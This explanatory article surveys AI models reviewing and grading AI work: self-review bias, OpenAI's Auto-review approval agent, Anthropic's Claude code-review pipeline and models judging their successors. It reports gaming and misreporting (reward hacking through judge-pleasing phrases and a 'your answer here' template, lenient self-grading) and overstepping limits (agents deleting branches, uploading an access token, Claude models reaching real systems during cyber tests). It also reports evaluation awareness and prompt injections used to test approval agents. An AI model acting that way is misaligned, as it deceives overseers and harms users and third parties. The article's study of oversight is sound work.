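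A model can also be too hard on its own work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad maths problems. A reviewer in a separate call approved or rejected each solution, and Gemini could revise a rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
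| None | | | 52% |
| Gemini itself | 15% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0% | 52% |

Gemini had by far the lowest false approval rate, yet the outside model gpt-oss-20b produced the only significant improvement in accuracy. Gemini's 18 mistaken rejections did little harm only because Gemini, as writer, ignored 15 of them. It changed its answer in the other three cases and got all three wrong. If it had acted on every rejection, accuracy would have fallen below 52%.

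The difference between 58% and 64% is not significant, and Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as approvals. This made gpt-oss-20b look more lenient than it was, because 16% of its reviews were unreadable. The results still show why a developer can't judge a reviewer by its false approval rate alone when the writer acts on the criticism.

The broadest evidence in favour of independence comes from Lu and colleagues, who paired 37 models as writers and checkers on nine kinds of problem. They measured how much accuracy would rise if the writer kept trying until the checker approved an answer:

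gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a writer is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers that a checker approves are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the writer and checker came from different model families, and smallest when a model checked itself.

Newer reasoning models such as Qwen3 gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1% to 2% of those by older Llama and Qwen models. A strong model's answers also contain fewer errors to remove, so some of the advantage of checking other model families may come from the larger number of errors in their answers.

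### Ten reviewers that could barely tell right from wrong

None of these separations helps much if the reviewers can't recognise the faults. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents, using much newer models, on series of 20 requests drawn from the history of real Python projects. Hidden tests showed which requests the agents had completed incorrectly.

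For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each agent and paired each with a correct one by the same agent for the same request. All ten models then judged all 2,180 implementations in fresh environments, without knowing which agent had written them. Unlike the reviewers in Xiang's study, the models could write and run tests, and they did not have to rewrite anything.

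Cuadron and Gupta summarised each reviewer with Youden's J:

J = share of wrong work rejected + share of correct work approved − 1

A reviewer that rejects 75% of wrong work and approves 87.5% of correct work scores 0.625. A reviewer scores 0 if it approves everything, rejects everything or guesses.

| Reviewer | Wrong work approved | Correct work rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
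| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |

(A review that ended without a decision counts against J but does not appear in the other two columns.)

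Seven reviewers approved nearly everything. The three OpenAI models rejected far more, but they rejected correct work almost as often as wrong work. GPT-6 Astra's false approval rate was about half that of Claude Opus 5.5, yet it was worse at telling correct work from wrong work. Even Opus 5.5 approved the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 18.8% of the pairs.

The faults in this experiment were hard to find. Each agent had submitted its wrong implementation as finished, usually after its own tests had passed, so the faults it could easily catch were already gone. Reviewers ran working tests in at least 94% of reviews, but even Opus 5.5's tests distinguished the wrong version from the correct one in only 12.8% of pairs. Reviewers would probably do better on a mix of faults that included obvious ones.

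Several models reviewed their own work more leniently than others' work. The OpenAI models approved 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of others'. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of others'. Claude Opus 5.5 approved 91% of its own wrong work and 75% of others'. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 showed smaller gaps of 5 and 4 points, and the remaining four models showed no clear difference.

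This leniency appeared even in fresh sessions with no author named, so starting a new session does not remove it. The OpenAI models were more likely to accept their own work, whether it was right or wrong, but they were about as good at telling right from wrong in their own work as in other models' work. They may have favored their own code because it followed the same interpretation of the request that they used when reviewing, while other models' code followed a different one. That would be more a shared error than a preference, but the experiment can't distinguish the two. Replacing such a model with an outside reviewer would let less bad work through but would also reject much more good work.

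Information from outside the models helped more. When a message told the agents only that hidden tests had failed, and gave them one chance to repair the work, the average share of series that ended with every test passing rose from 51% to 59%. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of rejection without details. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share by at most 2 points, but wrongly rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit. The three strict reviewers wrongly rejected 41% to 58% of correct work.

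### What should the reviewer see?

A fresh session lets the developer choose what the reviewer knows. In Song's experiment, withholding the original request raised F1 from 23.8% to 28.6% for Claude, from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 24.0% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It made no difference for GPT-5.4. None of the gains was significant, and Flash's shrank to 0.9 points when failed calls were counted as empty reviews. Song suggests that a reviewer who sees the request may check the work against it and overlook faults it doesn't mention.

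The planted errors also favoured withholding the request, because Song added them to finished work, where a reader could often spot a wrong fact or a contradiction without knowing what the user had asked for. But a writer that misunderstands the request can produce a flawless program for the wrong task, and a reviewer who hasn't seen the request cannot notice. This fits Trębacz and colleagues' finding that access to the whole project made OpenAI's code reviewer better.

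A reviewer can more easily do without the history of how the work came about. In early trials of repeated review, Song found that reviewers who saw the writer's answers began criticising the answers instead of the work. Telling them to treat the answers as background reduced this only slightly. The developers of *Aether.jl* (2026), a program that simulates magnetised gas and dust, review substantial changes in a separate session, often with a model from another family. They give the reviewing model the changed lines, the design document and the project's rules, but not the history.

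### When is each separation worth it?

A fresh session is worth using whenever a model has to approve work it has just finished, because it takes little effort and removes the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. But it is a poor source of new findings, and a developer who wants a second opinion gains little by asking the same model again.

A different model is worth its cost when it reviews well and the developer wants to catch as many errors as possible. The best way to find such a reviewer is to count how many errors each candidate fixes and how many correct answers it spoils on a sample of the writing model's work. A model doesn't qualify just because another company made it. If the outside model is much better at the task, it should probably do the writing.

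A weaker outside model should not be allowed to rewrite a stronger model's work. Letting it only comment prevents most of the damage but may achieve nothing. In Tanveer's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B changed none of the 100 answers and doubled token use.

The results from Cuadron and Gupta give little reason to expect that a fresh session or a different model will help much with faults that the writer's own tests miss. For those faults, a developer would do better to spend the money on tests written by someone who knows what the code is supposed to do.

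## What happens where one model already does both jobs?

OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models to write code and to review it, and both report that the reviews catch many faults. Most of their figures cover only the faults a reviewer raised, so they don't show how many it missed.

### How common is it?

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe in 2026. Kerner reported that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The figure also covers very different arrangements, since an agent could review its work in the same session or in a fresh one.

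Other estimates are lower. According to LeadDev's figures from another 2026 report, 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review, up from 17% a year earlier. Estimates evidently depend a good deal on the question asked and the people surveyed.

In the survey of 377, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent and not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Public records suggest less human review than the survey does. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents on GitHub, examined 268 merged pull requests by agents in the summer of 2026 and found no human reviewer on 54.5% of them. The sample covered projects that an organisation owned or that had at least ten stars. A developer may read an agent's change without leaving a review on GitHub, so some of these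 changes probably had a human reader.

Few organisations could tell whether giving one model both jobs let more defects through. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs track no code review metrics.

### Does OpenAI's reviewer go easy on OpenAI's code?

OpenAI's code reviewer shares its underlying model with Codex and checks code by both Codex and people, which allows a rough comparison. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues reported that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. The code was changed after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code by people. The researchers concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both, which suggested to them that sharing a model was not meaningfully weakening oversight.

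The comparison can't support much of that conclusion, because a lenient reviewer's mistakes are the comments it doesn't make. In a made-up example, people and Codex each submit code with 100 bugs, and the reviewer's comments lead to fixes at the rates OpenAI reported:

| | Bugs | Comments | Comments that led to a fix | Share of comments that led to a fix | Share of bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
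| Code by people | 100 | 100 | 53 | 53% | 53% |
| Code by Codex | 100 | 50 | 23 | 46% | 23% |

The share of comments that led to a fix falls by only 7 points, while the share of bugs caught falls by more than half. Knowing how often the reviewer comments on each kind of code would help a little, but Trębacz and colleagues gave no rate for human-written code to compare with the 36%.

Even the 7-point gap is hard to interpret. The reviewer may raise more false alarms on Codex's code, or authors may take less care with a change they didn't write. Authors also often used Codex to respond to the comments, so some code changes may partly reflect agreement between two copies of the model.

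The evidence on recall is less reassuring. In OpenAI's test with reduced computation, recall was lower on Codex's code throughout and also fell faster there. The test used bugs first reported by an earlier review model, so it leaves out any that both that model and the new reviewer tend to miss.

This doesn't prove leniency either. Codex may already have removed its easy mistakes by running tests, leaving bugs that would be hard for any reviewer to find. Testing a reviewer from another developer could help separate the two explanations. If its recall were also lower on Codex's code, harder bugs would probably explain the drop. If only OpenAI's reviewer did worse on that code, its connection to Codex would be the likelier cause.

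Trębacz and colleagues acknowledged that they had no clean, direct measurement and that the two kinds of code differ. They also saw fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but gave no figures. The evidence as a whole makes a collapse in oversight unlikely but is consistent with a moderate loss.

### How caution can look like leniency

OpenAI's rule that a comment should do more good than harm makes its reviewer quieter when false alarms are more costly. Suppose that catching a bug saves 10, checking a comment costs 1 and a false alarm costs a further 4. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, the reviewer should speak up when:

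10p − 1 − 4(1 − p) > 0, or p > 36%

If the penalty for a false alarm is 9 instead, the threshold rises to 53%. A reviewer that assigns a bug a 45% probability would report it in the first case but not in the second. The higher threshold would make it miss more bugs, even though it treats every writer alike.

A high threshold can also magnify a small bias. Suppose the reviewer assigns a 60% probability to a bug in a person's code, but only 50% to the same bug in code written by its own model. At a threshold of 36% it reports both bugs, and at 53% it reports only the one in the person's code.

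Developers can check for this because OpenAI's reviewer accepts instructions about how much to report, from only the most certain and critical faults to as many as possible. If it reports the missing bugs in Codex's code when told to report more, it had already detected them as possible bugs but left them out. If it still doesn't report them, it probably never detected them.

### Why OpenAI gave approvals to a separate agent

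A coding agent also needs permission for some actions while it works. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit one part of the file system and run local commands. Anything beyond that, such as connecting to a website, used to require either the user's approval or a mode with no restrictions.

Frequent approval requests made users careless. Some turned off the restrictions, and others approved commands they didn't understand. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had told Codex to allow every command that began with "python", which can start almost any program.

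*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative, in which a separate Codex agent reviews the main agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. The reviewing agent considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effects of the action, then approves or denies the request. OpenAI separated the roles because it trains the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval as another obstacle. A separate call also makes the approval policy easier to test and improve. OpenAI still develops both agents, and the reviewing agent runs on its GPT-5.4 model.

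In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The approving agent handled the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under the old system, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

An approval rate of 99% could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that the agent approves too much. OpenAI therefore tested it on artificial cases that it should deny:

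| Test | Share denied |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or weakened security settings | 90.3% |
| Planted instructions to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| Planted instructions of all kinds, including deleting or altering data | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark, where denying any action in the run counts | 96.1% |

The false approval rate for overeager actions was 9.7%. When the agent let planted instructions through, the researchers often agreed with it that they were not serious enough to block.

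If the agent catches 90.3% of dangerous actions in real use too, and all seven denials in the snapshot were correct, it missed fewer than one:

7 ÷ 0.903 − 7 = 0.75

If it catches only half of them, it missed seven. The snapshot would look the same in either case, so the estimate of what it missed depends on how closely the artificial cases resemble real ones. OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate on real requests doesn't help, because it comes from requests that users had approved, and some of those users didn't understand what they were approving.

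OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the agent into approving commands. A model that hides its aims could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where it needs no approval. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against such a model, but they watch for attempts by Codex to game the approving agent, and the system stops Codex after repeated denials.

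Anthropic has a similar arrangement for Claude Code, called auto mode, in which model-based classifiers handle approvals instead of the user. Anthropic's log of past incidents includes a model that deleted remote branches of a project after misreading an instruction and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models that took initiative in ways the user had not intended.

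### How Anthropic reviews Claude's code

Claude writes about 90% of the code in Claude Code and does most of the reviewing. Wang, Osmani and Lunt (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe the path of a typical change:

1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
2. Automated tests run on the pull request, and a failure blocks it.
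3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks the survivors by severity.
4. A separate review looks for security faults. Unresolved findings from either review block the change.
5. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody.
6. The tests run again on the latest version of the project. Anthropic's staff then use the change before it gradually reaches the public, and engineers can switch it off or undo it.

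Some parts of the code, including billing and the program that installs updates, always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

The votes mainly protect authors from false alarms. They can remove a finding but can't add one, so a bug that no agent notices never comes to a vote. Voters that share a blind spot could also reject a correct finding.

The team introduced these layers because people could no longer read every change. In Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, the number of changes per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. The Claude Code team now wants most changes to involve no more than one person, who can be the author, as long as incidents and reverts (removals of merged changes) don't rise.

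This is a shift from March, when Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) said the reviewing agents would not approve pull requests because approval was "still a human call". At that time, 54% of Anthropic's pull requests received substantive comments, up from 16% before the company introduced the system, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. Like OpenAI's figures, these don't measure what the reviewer missed. The 1% figure also leaves out any bad findings that engineers ignored without marking them incorrect.

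Agents now do much of the repair work as well. Osmani (2026) says in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that by the time an author returns to a pull request, an agent on the team has commonly fixed an issue that a reviewer found. Claude may therefore write a change, find a fault in it and repair the fault before a person looks. This saves authors time, but the team loses the evidence it got from a person deciding whether each comment deserved a fix.

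This cycle can run too long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that focused mostly on code that predated the change. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. That fits Song's finding that repeated review adds many more false alarms than real errors, though the limit could also miss errors that later rounds would find.

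### What falling reverts leave open

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is better evidence than a count of comments, because a revert usually means something went wrong with the code itself. If Claude had begun approving large numbers of obviously broken changes, the share reverted would probably have risen.

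The share of changes that are reverted can fall while the number of faults grows. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in one month and reverted 50, then merged 2,000 in a later month and reverted 60. The share fell from 5% to 3%, a drop of 40%, but users encountered 10 more bad changes.

Reverts also depend on someone noticing a problem and choosing that remedy. A security hole can go unnoticed for months, and engineers can turn off a faulty feature or fix it with a new change instead of reverting. If agents split their work into smaller pull requests, the share would fall even if the code were no better.

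The trend also does not show how much Claude's review contributed. The models and the volume of work changed over the same months, and each change also went through tests, staff use and a gradual release. The share might have fallen further with a reviewer from another company, or just as far with no AI reviewer. To find out, the team would have to send comparable changes through different kinds of review.

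### The objection that every reviewer is Claude

The developer paddo admires much of Anthropic's process but objects that the bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer are all Claude and so share its blind spots. In paddo's trials on past changes to a large project, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one task, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another task, no model from any company succeeded.

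In paddo's daily work, a model from another company reviews changes after Claude has reviewed them. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, the logs contain 51 such reviews that could be matched to an earlier Claude review. Of these, 45 found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real when it checked, and 29 found a serious one. One bug counted a customer's refund twice after a payment system timed out. Another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the outside models' findings were wrong.

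The logs are anecdotal evidence, as paddo acknowledges. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious finding. Some code changed between the two reviews, so Claude did not have the chance to catch every bug. Claude also ran at medium effort.

The logs also lack the most important comparison, a second review by Claude. Any second review may find something new, and in the controlled comparisons of reviewers, a different model's advantage depended heavily on its skill. But Claude decided which findings were real, and if it wrongly dismissed faults it couldn't recognise, the outside models did better than the logs show.

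Anthropic has one safeguard that paddo lacks. It turns each past incident into a test for the reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it improves the score. Because the tests come from faults that caused real problems, they don't depend on Claude's opinion of Claude's code. However, they don't cover faults that nobody has discovered.

### Models that help assess their successors

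Claude does both jobs in its own development. It writes much of Anthropic's code, and Anthropic uses it to test new models, judge the results and investigate failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks, states that the model is still far from replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. Claude can still influence an assessment without replacing them.

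Anthropic's staff were short of time and used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that runs the model's own tests. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical reading of the model's system card, highlights the passage where Anthropic discloses this and acknowledges the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". The critique doesn't show that Opus 4.6 interfered with the tests, but even an honest mistake in the testing software could distort the results.

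A second concern is the use of related models as judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card's evaluators mostly belong to the same model family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but does not suggest that the model is unsafe. Different versions of Claude have different weights, but a judge can still favour a related model, as GPT-5 did in experiments by Pombal and colleagues.

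Even an unbiased judge can only assess the behaviour it is shown. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript and a judge scored it. The scores indicated that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the system card gives little idea of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Replacing the judge with another company's model wouldn't solve that problem.

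Claude has also helped investigate its own misconduct. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered those transcripts in August while preparing files for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

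Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Four is a small number for judging a search, though. If Claude caught each incident independently with a probability of 70%, it would still find all four about a quarter of the time:

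0.7⁴ = 0.24

The agent never examined the missing transcripts, so the original failure wasn't leniency. The failure came to light because someone outside the company needed the files.

These incidents changed Anthropic's assessment of its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites the incidents as the reason for rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". Misalignment here means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

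### What outside assessors add

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned Claude models. Claude can look for gaps in the argument, but it is related to the models being assessed, or may be one of them. Anthropic's earlier *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a trial, included reviews by an internal team and by an outside reviewer, METR.

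METR's independence has had limits. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block the review's publication or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they could not check the report against Anthropic's underlying records.

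METR had much fuller access for its review of the risks from AI that automates AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

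The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, went further by running its own tests. In 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported the incident in August 2026. In October, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the institute published another independent report. Readers could therefore compare Anthropic's explanation with the institute's, and Anthropic could not have kept the incident secret.

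## What happens when the checker's feedback shapes the work?

When a checker grades work that follows its own advice, its scores often rise faster than the quality of the work. The work can still improve a great deal, especially when the score depends partly on something other than the model's own judgment.

In a revision loop, the checker criticises a draft, the writer revises it, and the checker grades the new version. A higher grade may mean only that the writer followed the checker's advice.

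In a made-up example, a model writes instructions for restoring a database from a backup but doesn't tell the user to stop the database first. A second copy of the model checks the instructions and doesn't know about that step either. After each round of checking, ten people try to follow the instructions.

| Version | Change the checker asked for | Checker's score | People who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
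| Draft | | 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Round 1 | Clearer headings | 7 | 4 of 10 |
| Round 2 | A worked example | 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Round 3 | Answers to common questions | 9 | 4 of 10 |

Only people who already know to stop the database succeed. The checker's requests were sensible but limited to improvements it could identify, and its score rose each time the writer made one.

### Revising a draft

An early study of this problem is *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). In one of its experiments, models translated sentences from languages such as Yoruba into English, then criticised and revised their own translations up to ten times. Scores ran from −25 to 0, which meant a perfect translation. The researchers defined self-bias as the average amount by which a model overrated its own work:

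self-bias = average of (model's score − true score)

When translating a sentence about mice that no longer had diabetes, GPT-4 reversed its meaning. Both GPT-4 and a human rater scored the translation −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 replaced "At this point" with "Presently" and "added" with "elaborated", but didn't correct the reversed meaning. It then gave itself a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

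A graduate student scored a sample of 50 Yoruba translations before and after the ten rounds. By those scores, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.06 to 14.6 and Gemini's from 9.62 to 17.6, and neither model's translations measurably improved. By an automatic measure, however, the translations had become more fluent and easier to understand.

Some of this growth may not be favouritism. The system kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher score, which favours revisions that the model overrates, even if its mistakes are random. Xu and colleagues saw a similar effect when a small Llama model picked its favourite from several of its own translations. Its self-bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 when it chose from 32.

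Better feedback, from a separate model with access to a correct translation, improved GPT-4's translation of the mouse sentence from −11 to −1 in two rounds. GPT-4 could therefore repair the sentence once it was told where the errors were, but a developer who needs a translation won't usually have a correct one to check against.

A history shared by writer and checker can also inflate the checker's scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model acted as both author and judge while revising 23 college application essays over five rounds. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores ended well above human readers' scores, which fell in the last round. Another GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without that history, gave scores close to the readers', so a general bias toward AI-written essays doesn't explain the gap.

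Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see. The judge clearly overrated the essays when both saw the same number of rounds, and more so when they saw three instead of one. When they saw different numbers, the overrating was no longer statistically significant, though with so few essays, some may have remained. GPT-4 overrated the essays less.

In *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent revised 30 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected or barely accepted, running new experiments where needed. Over five rounds, it received advice from a reviewer that saw only the latest draft. That reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. The average score from an outside AI reviewer, whose comments the agent never saw, rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65.

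The papers probably improved, but by less than the advising reviewer's scores suggest. Both gains count only each paper's best-scoring version, which inflates them, and the two reviewers may use the scale differently. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments, but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea, which it had to keep.

Advice from the same model can also make work worse. In *FinLFQA* (2025), every model tested answered financial questions worse after revising on its own feedback than it had in a single attempt. Feedback from a much larger Llama model helped one with 3 billion weights but not one with 1 billion. Models can also fail to use good advice. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites experiments in which models kept wrong answers despite feedback from a critic that had the right ones.

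A model can also revise the instructions that an agent follows. Vansh Wahi describes several such systems in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026). In one, a model rewrote a document-review agent's instructions to raise the agent's score from an AI judge. The new instructions told the agent to begin each explanation with terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults in the documents.

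### Turning a model's judgments into rewards

Unlike revision, training on the checker's feedback changes a model's weights, so habits that the checker rates highly may appear in all the model's later work.

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a set of principles, and the model criticises and revises its own answers according to them. A model then compares pairs of answers, and the developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that an AI judge can also supply the rewards directly. In self-rewarding training, a model scores several of its own answers and learns to give answers like the high-scoring ones more often.

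More recent systems have models grade themselves against a rubric. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 medical conversations with checklists written by physicians. The model decided which items its answer satisfied, and its reward was the share of the available points it earned. On harder questions graded by GPT-4.1, the model's score rose from 0.147 to 0.500, above GPT-5's 0.462.

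With the same grading settings, the model scored higher when it graded itself as it learned (0.486) than when a frozen copy of the original model graded it (0.446). Self-grading also cut the time per training step by up to 30%. But the answers became longer and less clear.

GPT-4.1 used physicians' checklists too, so the gain may partly reflect answers that satisfy checklists without being better overall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found signs of this in its training runs. Even with a stronger checker, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one preferred the original.

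Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried a simpler reward on school maths problems. After a small Qwen model answered, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and rewarded it according to the probability it gave to "Yes". Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as high as when it was trained with the real answers. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

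Adding judges from three other model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that most of the judges accepted. Showing the judge the correct answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

A model can also learn to exploit unexpected weaknesses in its checker. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model had to propose research ideas, and a judge compared them with the abstract of a real paper. The model learned to submit a template with the words "your answer here" in place of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave full marks. The average reward rose from near zero to almost 1 before the researchers read some of the top-scoring answers and noticed the problem.

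A model doesn't always find a weakness during training, though. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a judge with deliberately added biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. In most settings, the biased judge's scores kept rising while unbiased scores stalled or fell. In two settings this didn't happen, perhaps because the model rarely produced the behaviour the judge would have rewarded.

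### Learning to criticise one's own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek model that writes and checks mathematical proofs in ordinary language, provides some of the strongest evidence that one model can do both jobs. But when the researchers asked an earlier version to write and assess a proof in one reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws.

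They trained that checker on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A checker could earn full marks by giving the right score for an invented reason, so they also trained a model to judge whether the reported faults were real. The writer then had to assess each of its own proofs, and its reward depended on both the proof and the assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of own score × quality of criticism

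accuracy of own score = 1 − |own score − checker's score|

If the checker gives a proof 0, a writer that rated it perfect earns nothing, while one that reports the failure and explains it well earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns the maximum of 1. A writer therefore can't gain by overrating a proof that the checker rejects, but it can earn full marks for a flawed proof if both it and the checker miss the flaw.

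The proofs eventually became hard for people to score quickly. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced the mathematicians with many automated checks of each proof. A proof received full marks only if none of the checks found a fault that other checks confirmed. Shao and colleagues report that the automated scores agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure. A proof with an error that every check missed would have entered the training data marked as correct.

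The finished model wrote, checked and revised its proofs without help from another model. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the high marks can't simply be the result of the model grading its own work too leniently.

### When the judge is related to the training data

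A judge can favour a model that it has never trained or advised. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer trains a "student" model on text from, say, GPT-4o and then uses GPT-4o to evaluate it. The student may have picked up a style that GPT-4o rates highly.

The researchers trained copies of the same small model on answers from different large models, then had the large models judge the students against each other. Suppose GPT-4o says its student wins 60% of comparisons against Gemini's student, while Gemini says GPT-4o's student wins only 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it:

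(60% − 50%) ÷ 50% = 20%

The preference leakage score averages this excess over the two judges and their students. The results for students of GPT-4o and Gemini depended on how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

| Relation between judge and data source | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data source had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
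| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed little or no effect, with scores close to zero even when each judge had supplied its student's data. The measure also doesn't show which judge was right, because the main experiment had no human verdicts.

Students pick up less of the judge's preferences when they learn from its comparisons instead of copying its answers. Learning from comparisons lowered the score from 23.6% to 5.2%, which is somewhat reassuring for constitutional methods, since they also use comparisons. In a later test, rewriting the students' answers to remove their style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges recognised their students' answers at about the rate expected by chance, so they probably favoured the style without recognising its source.

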